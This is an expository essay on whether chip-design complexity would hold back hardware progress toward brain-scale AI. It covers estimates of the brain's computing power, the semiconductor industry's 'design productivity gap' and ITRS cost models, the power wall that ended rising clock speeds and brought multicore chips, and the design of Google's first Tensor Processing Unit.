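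Scaling from retina to brain is the least reliable step, and Moravec's own estimate changed with his method. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he arrived at 10¹² in the 1970s by comparing switching operations in brains and circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. His 1998 chapter gives the brain 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. By those numbers, scaling by volume instead of neuron count raises the estimate by a factor of 100, more than the tenfold increase he recalls.

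Even 10¹² operations a second seemed absurdly high in the 1970s, when AI researchers had computers that did a million. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy thought existing machines were fast enough and only ideas were missing. In 1974 Moravec thought it might be possible to connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, and guessed this would take about ten years and a few billion dollars. Nobody tried it, but the idea is relevant to the stall Vinge described because most of the extra computing would have come from copies of a part Intel had already designed.

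Moravec assumed that an efficient program could reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without imitating each neuron. His total works out at about 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he considered probably too few to simulate a real one. The number is far larger if the details inside each cell matter. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes a 1985 article in *Byte* magazine by John Stevens about completely simulating a retinal nerve cell. Simulating 10 milliseconds of one cell would take at least several minutes on a Cray supercomputer, and the retina has 10 million or more such cells. If "several" means three minutes and the Cray did 100 million operations a second, the retina needs about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Moravec's figure for the retina is about 20 billion times lower.

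In Edge's *The Singularity*, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known advocate of the Singularity, estimates that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection.

The most careful estimate of the brain's computing power is by Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives most weight to a count of signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions that carry signals between neurons. He thinks a neuron probably fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He expects learning to fit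 within the same range, and other processes, such as slow chemical signals, to add little.

Carlsmith also updated Moravec's method. The retina does more than detect edges and movement; for example, it adapts to different light levels and can anticipate motion. Neural networks that predict the firing of its cells suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers. Another estimate starts from a network that recognizes images about as fast as people do. Scaling it up required what he called "very made-up" guesses about what share of the brain does comparable work and how much better the brain does it.

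| Estimate | Starting point | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | switching operations | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1980s | retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1990s | retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil | connections between neurons | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith | signals crossing synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith | image-recognition networks | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
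| Carlsmith | neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |

Much of the spread comes from a few choices. Kurzweil's rate of 200 calculations per second per connection is at least 200 times Carlsmith's firing rate, which more than accounts for the difference between 2 × 10¹⁶ and the middle of Carlsmith's range. The rest depends largely on how much the detail inside a cell affects what a person can do, which neuroscientists cannot yet measure. Some start with simple models and add detail when they have evidence that it matters, while others assume every detail matters until someone shows otherwise.

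Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He found some support for the upper figure in physics. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases information, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations a second. This limit is not strict, because the brain may not work through such operations. All these estimates are of how much computing power would be enough. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better bridge might need fewer.

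Vinge's ten-billion-fold gap implies a requirement of 10¹⁹ operations a second if measured from the supercomputers of 1990, or 10²¹ if the largest machines of 1992 were already 100 times faster. This is 100 to 10,000 times the top of the range Carlsmith found most plausible, though within what he considered possible. One chip can reach his central figure, since a single B200 exceeds 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that neural networks use. But a mind would also need memory and fast data movement, which Carlsmith left out of his estimates and noted are often the real bottleneck.

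### Running a mind and training one

These figures describe a machine that runs a mind once someone has the right program. Getting the program takes much more computing. For neural networks, this is done by training, in which the computer runs the network on many examples and adjusts it slightly after each batch. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture. Training it took about 10¹⁹ operations, a billion times as many.

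Running a mind requires a certain number of operations *per second*, while training one requires a total number of operations, which a slow machine can also reach if it has enough time. Suppose a program needs 10¹⁵ operations per second and, like a person, takes 30 years to learn, or about a billion seconds. Training it takes 10²⁴ operations. One machine running it at normal speed would need the full 30 years, but 10,000 such machines could finish in little more than a day if they shared the work perfectly. The total rises to 10²⁷ operations if the program learns a thousand times less efficiently than a person, or if researchers go through a thousand failed attempts before they find one that works.

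Vinge thought that writing the software would involve many false starts, so intelligent machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. In 1998, Moravec instead proposed training programs on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those that fit inside a robot. Since one robot can copy what another has learned, the results could then be installed in any number of cheaper machines. This would spread the cost of training over all the copies, just as the cost of designing a chip is spread over every chip made.

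For the design argument, this means meeting a large training requirement primarily takes *more* chips. Better chips would make training cheaper and faster, but a company that can connect 10,000 copies of an existing chip does not have to wait for them.

### The complexity brake

In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" would delay the Singularity far beyond 2045, the date Kurzweil had predicted. This brake is easy to confuse with Vinge's stall, but they attributed it to the difficulty of understanding the brain, not of designing chips.

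Allen and Greaves (2011) argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that fast hardware is useless without the right software, and that nobody can write this software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They argued that this understanding gets harder to reach as research proceeds, because scientists need ever more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into premises and lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

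Kurzweil answered within about a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title the essay played on. His main argument, made in a later book that the science writer Matt Ridley found persuasive, is that the genome contains only about 25 million bytes of information for building a brain, and that the brain repeats certain basic pattern-recognizing circuits perhaps 300 million times. Moravec had similarly argued in 1998 that a few billion bits of genome cannot specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, so the brain must consist largely of regular structures, which learning then trims into shape.

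This is Lattin's regularization factor applied to the brain, and it has the same limits. Repetition reduces how much a builder has to specify, but it helps much less in understanding how the finished thing works, especially when experience has changed every copy. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used their field's standard methods to study a simulated 6502, an early microprocessor. They could observe and alter anything in it, but still failed to recover a meaningful account of how it processes information. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had simulated one that behaved like a real worm across a wide range of situations.

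Allen and Greaves may well have been right about how slowly people come to understand brains, but they were wrong that the software had to wait for that understanding. AI developers took the third route and trained large networks from scratch, without a detailed theory of the brain or of what the networks had learned.

Allen and Greaves's essay mentions chips only as an example of something simple. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes at length in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast the brain, where evolution has refined every circuit separately, with a computer, which has "billions of identical transistors in regular memory arrays" and a processor with only a few different elements. This understates the difficulty of designing processors, but it describes memory well, and Vinge had expected memory to be one of the things that kept improving after everything else stopped.

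## 1997 to 2013: the design productivity gap and why it did not stop the industry

Vinge had offered no evidence that design work would hold hardware back, but in 1997 the chip industry published some. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, warned that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40% a year and design capability by only about 20%, as Foster (2013) recalls in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*. Engineers called the growing difference between the two the design productivity gap. If these growth rates continued, factories would soon be able to make far more transistors than designers could use.

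### Two sets of growth rates

The number of transistors on leading chips had been growing by 58% a year, while the productivity of processor designers had grown by 21%, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997), an American forerunner of the international roadmap. Many accounts repeat these figures. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) reproduces a similar chart dated March 1996, with curves that rise by roughly 60% and 20% a year. William Spencer of SEMATECH called that chart the consensus of design experts in industry, government and universities. He asked whether anyone would be able to design the logic chips with 100 million transistors that the industry planned for 2010, and saw "no complete solution".

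The two versions nearly agree about design and differ about manufacturing. Foster, in *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, has a slide that equates 58% a year with a doubling every 18 months and 41% with a doubling every two years. Both are common statements of Moore's law, so the 40% version probably just assumes the slower one. Intel's leading processors had grown at the slower rate between 1978 and 1989. Over ten years the choice makes a large difference:

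| Yearly growth in transistors and in design productivity | Transistors per chip after ten years | Output per designer | Designers needed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% and 21% | 97 times | 6.7 times | 14 times |
| 40% and 20% | 29 times | 6.2 times | 4.7 times |

To finish in the same time, a company with 100 designers on its leading chip would need about 470 after ten years at the slower rates and about 1,440 at the faster ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association used the faster rates, under which teams would grow by 30% a year. Its design experts agreed that "a crisis is approaching". They thought that teams of more than 250 to 300 people were becoming inefficient and hard to manage, and a team of 50 that grows by 30% a year reaches about 250 in six years.

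The people who drew these charts often had something to gain from them. EEJournal (2013) joked that every presentation by a design-software company had opened with the same two slides, the first showing Moore's law and the second a shallower line for what engineers could design. The calculation also assumes that every transistor takes the same amount of work to design, although Lattin had shown in 1979 that most devices on a processor could be copies. The Association expected companies to build more of each chip from blocks that engineers had already designed and checked. Its targets for this design reuse rose from 40% in 1997 to 90% in 2012.

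### The cost model of 2001

By 2001 the roadmap had become international, and its design experts had started to express the problem in dollars. That year's ITRS design chapter called the cost of design "the greatest threat to continuation of the semiconductor roadmap". Its main example was a chip with three million logic gates for a handheld organizer, which cost about $15 million to design. Without the improvements in design methods made since 1993, it would have cost $342 million.

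The model behind these figures is simple. It divides the number of gates on the chip by the number that one designer completes in a year, then multiplies the result by the yearly cost of a designer and the designer's software. The research firm Gartner Dataquest put a designer's output in 1990 at 4,000 gates, or 16,000 transistors. (That is already 6 to 13 times Lattin's rate for layout alone.) It put output in 2001 at 91,000 gates. Salary and overheads start at $181,568 in 1990 and rise 5% a year, and software starts at $99,301 and rises 3.9% a year, so by 2001 a designer-year costs about $462,000. The two estimates are then roughly:

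3,000,000 gates ÷ 91,000 gates per designer-year × $462,000 = $15 million

3,000,000 gates ÷ 4,000 gates per designer-year × $462,000 = $346 million

The second result is within about 1% of the published figure. So the $342 million is the cost of designing a 2001 chip at 1990 productivity. Nobody would have paid that for an organizer chip, and according to the chapter, companies without better methods might have had to put less on their chips. The 23-fold saving comes entirely from the model's assumption that productivity rose 23-fold.

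That assumption is uncertain. A Japanese working group estimated that a designer in 1999 could complete 360,000 gates of new logic a year, or 720,000 gates of reused logic. Dataquest's estimate for the same year was 56,000. The estimates differ by a factor of 6 to 13, which is about as much as the gap was expected to grow in a decade.

Later editions kept the model and added improvements. The list in the ITRS's 2009 *Design* chapter runs as follows up to that year:

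| Year | Improvement | Productivity multiplied by | Gates per designer-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | RTL as the starting point | | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Design teams do their own automatic placement and routing | 1.39 | 5,550 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from RTL to layout | 1.64 | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of blocks of 2,500 to 74,999 gates | 4.4 | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of blocks of 75,000 to 1 million gates | 1.39 | 56,000 |
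| 2001 | One integrated set of tools from RTL to layout | 1.64 | 91,000 |
| 2003 | One integrated set of verification tools | 1.38 | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling of hardware and software above RTL | 1.6 | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of blocks of more than 1 million gates | 3 | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical cores around a main processor | 2 | 1,200,000 |

The example chip also grew. In the ITRS's 2007 *Design* chapter, it is a 17-million-gate chip for portable consumer devices. Its hardware cost $15.5 million to design, and would have cost about $900 million without the improvements. By 2009 it had 31.6 million gates and cost $15.7 million, compared with $1.8 billion without the improvements. Over the eight years to 2009, the model's hardware cost stayed almost level while the number of gates rose tenfold, so the cost per gate fell from about $5 to 50 cents. Software costs rose. In 2007 the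 chip's software cost more than its hardware design for the first time, at $24 million, and by 2009 it cost $29.6 million. According to *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, by Kahng, Lee and Li, the 2013 edition put the total at $45.4 million, compared with $1 billion if there had been no improvements after 2000. With no further improvements after 2013, the total would reach $3.4 billion in 2028.

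If the table is right, the gap stopped growing at about the time SEMATECH raised the alarm. Productivity rises by 18% a year from 1990 to 1995, close to the 21% in the American roadmap, and then by 42% a year from 1995 to 2009, which is enough to keep up with a doubling of transistors every two years. (The chapter itself gives an average of 39.6% a year since 1990, but its own figures work out at 35%.)

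There is good reason to doubt the later rows, though. The 2001 roadmap predicted that an "intelligent testbench" would raise productivity by 37.5% in 2003. The 2007 and 2009 editions credit the same 37.5% gain in 2003 to a set of verification tools, and list an intelligent testbench for 2011, worth another 37.5%. The gain for 2005 also kept its predicted size, 60%, under a new name. These gains look like old forecasts that nobody replaced with measurements. The costs without improvements are also doubtful. The table shows productivity rising 150-fold by 2007, which would make the 2009 cost without improvements about $2.4 billion, not $1.8 billion.

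### What reuse contributed

Reuse accounts for most of the gain in the model. The three kinds of block reuse together multiply productivity by 18, and the identical cores, another form of copying, double it again. The other five improvements together multiply it by eight.

*System Drivers*, another chapter of the 2001 ITRS, reports estimates that designing a block for other teams to reuse takes two to five times as much work as designing one for a single chip, because the designers have to describe how it behaves in surroundings they do not know. It also assumes that reusing a block takes half as much work as designing new logic, since engineers must still learn how the block works, connect it and check the result. On these figures, a block that takes twice as much work to design breaks even at its third use, and one that takes five times as much breaks even at its ninth. Reuse therefore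 suits functions that many chips need, and gives an advantage to suppliers that can sell the same block to many customers.

The 18-fold gain still seems too high. Wong and colleagues estimate that teams write 20–30% of their RTL from scratch. At that rate, reuse would reduce the work by a factor of only three to five, even if the reused code took no work at all. The saving may be larger when measured in gates, because one reused processor core can appear on a chip many times. But their estimate also suggests that, measured in code, the industry has not yet reached the 90% reuse that the Association wanted by 2012.

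### Chips full of memory

*System Drivers* also projects what would happen if productivity did fall behind. It assumes a team has ten person-years to design a chip of one square centimetre. Memory takes almost no design work. For logic, the projection starts from the Japanese figures for 1999 and assumes that productivity grows by 42% with each generation of manufacturing technology, while the number of transistors that fit on a chip roughly doubles. The roadmap's generations were about three years apart, so 42% is about 12% a year, well below the 20% in SEMATECH's warning.

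In 2001 the team can choose almost any mix of memory, new logic and reused logic. By 2016 it can finish on time only if about 95% of the chip is memory. If productivity doubles with each generation instead, the team can still choose as freely as in 2001.

In this projection, the factories stay busy and transistor counts keep rising, but the shortage of design effort affects what the transistors do, much as in Vinge's scenario of 2005. Transistor counts alone therefore cannot show whether design has kept up.

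A high share of memory could also result from power limits, so it would not prove that design had fallen behind. The ITRS projected a similar mix for the organizer chip, which could use only 0.1 watts. Because logic uses much more power than memory, memory would dominate the chip by 2016 without better power management, however productive its designers were.

Large processors, at least, did not become almost entirely memory. Chan, Kahng and colleagues found in *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* that graphics units, display ports, network circuits and other parts outside the main cores took up around 30% of a processor by about 2013. These parts are mainly logic, so they alone exceed the projected 5% for logic several times over. But processor companies put far more than ten person-years into a design, so this result is weak evidence about chips that small teams make for small markets.

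### The case that the gap never happened

In 2013 Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at the design-software company Mentor Graphics (later Siemens EDA), argued that the industry had never felt the effects of the design productivity gap. He used a 2012 survey by the Wilson Research Group to identify the trends that had prevented those effects.

The growth in chip size supports his view. Spencer had wondered whether anyone could design a logic chip with 100 million transistors by 2010. By 2013, engineers at Nvidia were writing about chips with a billion gates, which is about four billion transistors at the roadmap's ratio of four transistors per gate.

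But those engineers were complaining. *21st Century Digital Design Tools* argues that the software of the time was built on ideas meant for designs of at most a few million gates, causing months of delay between the final RTL and tape-out. Moving an existing design to a new manufacturing process was also slow and laborious. The paper proposes assembling chips from large modules with simple, standard connections, so that getting from final RTL to tape-out takes days. By a rule of thumb in the 2001 roadmap, each extra week of design time puts a chip about 1% further behind in performance, because competitors' chips improve in the meantime. A three-month delay would then put it about 13% behind.

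Others in the industry also described a problem of time and money. *Design productivity can grow by 8X, says Synopsys VP* (McGrath, 2006) reports that an executive at Synopsys, another design-software company, said customers worried less about whether their chips would work. The main limitation now seemed to be how much time and how many people a design took. In *The rise and fall of productivity*, Collett (2010) wrote that productivity was rising in absolute terms but falling relative to chip complexity, and that the relative decline had recently steepened. He inferred this partly from the steady growth of design teams. Collett ran a company that measured design productivity, so he had data on many projects but also a reason to stress the problem. If he was right, companies kept up partly by hiring, as they would have to according to the 1997 calculation.

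In one of the few direct tests of design software, Kahng and colleagues gave the same three small designs to four versions of a leading placement and routing program, released between 2010 and 2015. On a 45-nanometre process, the 2010 version's layouts used 13% more wire and 9% more power than the 2015 version's, a modest improvement over five years. But on a newer 28-nanometre process, the 2010 and 2012 versions could not finish one of the designs and left more than 5,000 violations of the layout rules. Much of the progress in this software seems to have gone into coping with harder manufacturing processes, which the roadmap calls silicon complexity. This work is necessary but does little to increase the number of gates a designer can handle.

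Foster considered verification a more serious problem than the original gap. He argued that silicon capacity grows exponentially while verification effort grows *double*-exponentially, and that the methods that had closed the design gap would not be enough to close this one. The number of states a chip can be in grows double-exponentially too. A circuit with 10 one-bit stores has 1,024 states, one with 20 has about a million, and one with 40 has about a trillion, because doubling the number of stores squares the number of states. No company could pay for effort that grew like this for long, so engineers check a shrinking share of the possible cases and have to choose them well. Reuse helps less with verification than with design, because engineers still have to check each new combination of blocks.

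### Density that products did not achieve

Around the time Foster was dismissing the gap, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, found a different one. The 1997 warning was about having more transistors than designers could use, while Kahng's group looked at how many transistors companies fit into a given area. Each new generation of manufacturing makes the finest details about 30% smaller in each direction, which should double the number of transistors per square millimetre. Kahng reports in *Lithography-Induced Limits to Scaling of Design Quality* that the density of real products had increased by a factor of only about 1.6 per generation since 2007. At that rate, a chip is 4.1 times as dense after three generations, about half the expected 8 times.

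To revise the roadmap's models for 2013, Chan and colleagues used reports from Chipworks, a firm that analysed the physical structure of finished chips. They measured the area of the basic memory cell and of a simple logic gate relative to the spacing of the wires in the lowest metal layer. Between the 65-nanometre and 20-nanometre generations, the memory cell stayed the same size by this measure and the logic gate became slightly smaller. The basic cells had therefore shrunk at least as fast as the wires, which suggests that the loss came from wires that shrank too slowly or from wasted space around the cells. Chan and colleagues attribute the loss to difficulties with the wires, restrictions on layout, and the growing safety margins that designers add because transistors vary and wear out.

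Manufacturing clearly caused some of this. At 20 nanometres and below, factories could no longer print the finest layers in a single exposure, so they split each one between two or three masks, which limits the shapes that designers can place next to each other. According to figures Kahng cites, a flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) shrinks to 84% of its old area with two masks and to 59% with three when it moves from a 20-nanometre to a 14-nanometre process. Printing in one exposure with extreme ultraviolet light would reduce it to 50%, the full gain.

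Design methods also waste space. For example, the insulation between two wires wears out faster when the wires carry opposite signals, and the usual estimate of a chip's lifetime assumes that neighbouring wires always do. When Chan and Kahng used the signals the wires were likely to carry, the estimated lifetimes of four designs were 1.7 to 2.8 times as long. Engineers who rely on the pessimistic estimate leave more space between wires than the chip needs.

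Kahng thought that the effects of printing "may well be outweighed by weaknesses in design methodology and tooling". He did not quantify each one's share, but he did make a projection, which he called optimistic, that better design techniques could recover one full generation of density in desktop and server processors between 2013 and 2019. This would require reducing the wasted area in logic to 63% of its 2013 level. If that was realistic, design caused a substantial part of the shortfall, but Kahng specializes in design software and may have been inclined to see the problem there.

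### Whether the forecast was wrong or averted

The crisis predicted in 1997 did not happen. Companies went on to design chips far larger than the ones Spencer had doubted were possible. The arithmetic behind the warning was sound, because teams would have had to grow several-fold within a decade if productivity had kept growing by 20% a year and every transistor had needed the same work as before. But designers increasingly filled chips with existing blocks, which reduced the work per transistor. Productivity probably also grew faster than 20% a year, although the roadmap's figures are too weak to show by how much.

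There is little sign that the warning worked. Companies were already reusing blocks when it appeared. The Association's reuse target for 1997 was 40%, and Dataquest dates the largest single gain from reuse to the same year. The warning did not lead to a surge in spending either. Kahng and colleagues show that the revenue of design-software companies stayed at just over 2% of chip sales for about two decades, and the 2009 roadmap still contained the complaint that the industry invested far more in manufacturing technology than in design. Every company had its own design costs to reduce and would probably have turned to reuse without a forecast. The roadmap may have helped companies and universities agree on what to work on, but that is harder to measure.

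A milder form of the forecast did come true. Designs took longer and needed more people than companies wanted, and by 2013 products were not using all the density that manufacturing offered, partly because of how engineers designed them. This fits Vinge's symposium wording, in which hardware only falls behind its trend.

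## 2004 to 2022: from elaborate processors to many copies of simple ones

While the industry worried about having too few designers for its transistors, processor designers were getting less benefit from each transistor they added to a core, the part of a processor that carries out a program's instructions. Until about 2004, most processors had a single core. Companies then began to put several on a chip, and the makers of graphics and AI chips later used thousands and eventually hundreds of thousands of identical parts. This saved a great deal of design work, but companies did it mainly because of heat.

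### Pollack's rule

A simple core carries out one instruction after another. To make it faster without raising the clock speed, designers add circuits that find independent instructions, which the core can carry out at the same time. Branches make this difficult because the program continues in one of two ways, depending on a result that may not be ready yet. The core has to predict which way the program will go and discard the work if the prediction was wrong.

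Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, describe a modern core with up to 60 instructions in progress at once, about 15 of them branches. If the core predicts each branch correctly 95% of the time, it gets all 15 right only 46% of the time. To get all 15 right 90% of the time, it would need 99.3% accuracy on each branch. They also report that an Intel Core i7 running 12 test programs wasted instructions equal to between 1% and 39% of those it completed, with an average of 19%.

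Better guessing takes more circuits for smaller gains. Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, put numbers on this in a conference talk. Pollack (1999), in *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies*, compared successive Intel designs made with the same manufacturing process. The 486 took up 3.1 times the area of the 386, the Pentium 3.2 times the area of the 486, and the Pentium Pro 2.1 times the area of the Pentium. As a rule, a new design needed two to three times the area of the old one and was 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast on ordinary programs. This is close to a square root (√2 is 1.41 and √3 is 1.73), and engineers now call it Pollack's rule:

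performance of a core ∝ √(area of the core)

A company that doubles the size of its core therefore gets about 1.4 times the speed. If it instead uses the added area for a second copy of the old core, it gets up to twice the throughput, as long as the work can be divided between the two. The gain is smaller in practice, and Borkar (2007), in *Thousand Core Chips*, expected two cores to give 70–80% more performance than one.

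The difference grows with the number of cores. Borkar, also at Intel, compared 12 large cores of 60 million transistors each with 144 small ones of 5 million each, within the same power limit. By Pollack's rule, a small core is 1/√12, or 0.29, times as fast as a large one, so the 144 small cores together do as much work as 42 large ones, three and a half times as much as the 12.

The rule summarizes a few generations of Intel processors and has no deeper theory behind it. The gain from adding cores also depends on the software. Under Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, the part of a program that must run in sequence limits this gain. In Borkar's example, 6.7% of a program must run in sequence. On 16 cores it runs 1 ÷ (0.067 + 0.933/16) = 8 times as fast as on one, and no number of cores can make it more than 15 times as fast. Most programs of the time were written for one core,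 so companies had good reason to keep improving single cores for as long as they could. Berkeley Lab's *The MANYCORE Revolution* describes the late single-core designs as arguably over-engineered, for gains of a few percentage points.

### The end of rising clock speeds

For decades, smaller transistors had also allowed faster clocks without increasing a chip's power use. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2018) explains why, using reasoning that Robert Dennard of IBM worked out in 1974. When a transistor's dimensions shrink by half, four fit in the space of one. If the voltage and current also fall by half, each uses a quarter of the power, so the chip as a whole uses no more than before.

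By the late 1990s Intel was departing from this recipe. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to its capacitance, the square of the voltage and the clock frequency. According to Pollack, each new manufacturing process reduced capacitance to 0.7 times its old value but voltage only to about 0.8 times. Intel also doubled the clock frequency with each process, when the smaller transistors alone would have allowed an increase of half. Each transistor then used

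0.7 × 0.8² × 2 = 0.9

times as much power as before. Since twice as many fitted into the same area, a chip of constant size used 1.8 times as much power with each generation. Designers could not simply lower the voltage further, because transistors that switch at lower voltages leak more current when they are off. Pollack concluded that "the constraint is power – not manufacturability". He expected that at constant power the number of logic transistors would grow by only about 50% per generation, compared with more than 200% in the past.

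In the spring of 2002 Intel still expected to take the Pentium 4 design to 10 GHz, as AnandTech recalls. In May 2004 it cancelled two future processors, code-named Tejas and Jayhawk, to develop chips with two cores. An Intel spokesperson spoke of "reprioritizing our resources", according to Semiconductor Digest (2004), but *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), the Kurzweil Library's summary of a New York Times article, reports that Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". Intel then cancelled the fastest Pentium 4 it had planned, which left 3.8 GHz as the Pentium 4's top speed. Clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold in 25 years, according to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*.

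Design complexity can hardly have caused this, because raising the clock speed had required little new design. In Pollack's example, the Pentium III reached 600 MHz with the same basic core as the 300 MHz Pentium II. Redesigning slow paths added only about 50 MHz, and the rest came from the manufacturing process.

Complexity had more to do with why Intel and its competitors then put several cores on each chip. They could have kept the clock speed constant and used their transistors for larger cores instead, but larger cores were hard to design. The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors already reported that a single processor took thousands of engineer-years and reached the market with hundreds of bugs. It expected several cores per chip partly because companies needed to reuse logic they had already designed and checked. In 2007, slides from Berkeley Lab listed power and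 the difficulty of designing and checking chips as separate problems, and recommended small, regular cores for both. The slides also noted that checking the most advanced processors took more people than designing them.

But even if larger cores had taken no effort to design, a core with twice the logic would have used about twice the power for 1.4 times the speed. *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, a 2006 report from the University of California, Berkeley, explains the switch to multicore chips by the combination of power, slow memory and a shortage of independent instructions. The report calls these three together a "Brick Wall", and design effort is not among them. Slides published by USENIX quote the Berkeley researchers' description of the switch as "a retreat from even greater challenges".

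Vinge's stall was supposed to begin in the early 2000s, and for single cores this was about right. Their performance on standard tests had been growing by 52% a year. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* shows that annual growth fell to 23% after the switch to several cores, then to 12%, and finally to 3%, a rate at which performance takes about 20 years to double. The cause was mostly heat, not the failure to automate design that Vinge had described. Factories also kept fitting more transistors on each chip, but these were useful only if people could find work that many slow cores could share.

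### Why neural networks suit repetition

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by its own number, called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 neurons has 65,536 weights, so it needs 65,536 multiplications for each set of inputs. Doing the multiplications and additions for many sets of inputs is the same as multiplying one large table of numbers, or matrix, by another.

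None of these multiplications depends on the result of another, so a chip can do them all at once. The order of operations is also known in advance, so there are no branches to predict, and a chip designed for this work can leave out the circuits that made large cores so inefficient. The layers must be computed in sequence, which limits the gain as Amdahl's law predicts, but each layer contains a lot of work that can be done in parallel.

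The programs are short as well. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, list six networks that made up 95% of the work of running neural networks in Google's data centres. Each had 5 million to 100 million weights but only 100 to 1,500 lines of code. These networks are close to the "simple, large structures" that Vinge had expected to keep improving after progress elsewhere stopped.

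### The first Tensor Processing Unit

Google had considered special chips since 2006 but had always decided against them, because its data centres had enough spare capacity to run the few suitable programs almost for free. This changed in 2013, when its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognize speech would double the computing its data centres had to do. The company started an urgent project to build a chip to run trained networks, and bought graphics processors to train them.

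The result was the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google began to use in 2015. Its main part is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 cells that each multiply two eight-bit numbers and add the product to a running total. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson had proposed such arrays in the late 1970s, but *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) calls the TPU the first commercially successful processor based on one.

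A two-by-two grid of cells is enough to show how it works. Suppose a layer takes the inputs 5 and 6 and has two outputs, 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, with 1 above 2 in the left column and 3 above 4 in the right column. The inputs then move through the grid from left to right, while the running totals move down. The 5 enters the top row in the first clock cycle. The 6 enters the bottom row one cycle later, when the running total arrives from the cell above.

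| Clock cycle | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | top cell: 1 × 5 = 5 | |
| 2 | bottom cell: 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 (first output) | top cell: 3 × 5 = 15 |
| 3 | | bottom cell: 15 + 4 × 6 = 39 (second output) |

The top left cell finishes with this pair of inputs in the first cycle, so it can start on the next pair in the second. Once the grid is full, every cell does useful work in every cycle.

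*Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) gives 2N + B cycles as the total time for a grid of N by N cells to process B sets of inputs. On the TPU, 200 sets take 2 × 256 + 200 = 712 cycles, or about a millionth of a second at its clock speed of 700 MHz. If the next batch follows without a pause, it adds only about 200 cycles. At full speed the chip does 65,536 multiplications and as many additions in each cycle, or 92 trillion operations a second.

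The grid also saves energy, because reading a number from a large memory on the chip uses much more energy than multiplying it. In the TPU, each input leaves the memory once and then passes through 256 cells, and the running totals go back to memory only when they reach the bottom of the grid.

The grid's main disadvantage is its fixed shape. A 300 by 300 matrix of weights does not fit into 256 by 256 cells, so software has to divide it into four pieces. They occupy the grid for as long as 262,144 weights would, although the matrix has only 90,000, so about two-thirds of the cells' work is wasted.

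Control logic, the irregular part for which Intel had needed automatic layout in the 1980s, takes up 2% of the TPU, compared with around 30% of an Intel Skylake core. The TPU has only about a dozen kinds of instruction, and an ordinary processor in the same server sends them, so the TPU does not have to fetch its own. Google's team designed, checked, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, slightly less time than OpenAI later took to get Jalapeño to tape-out.

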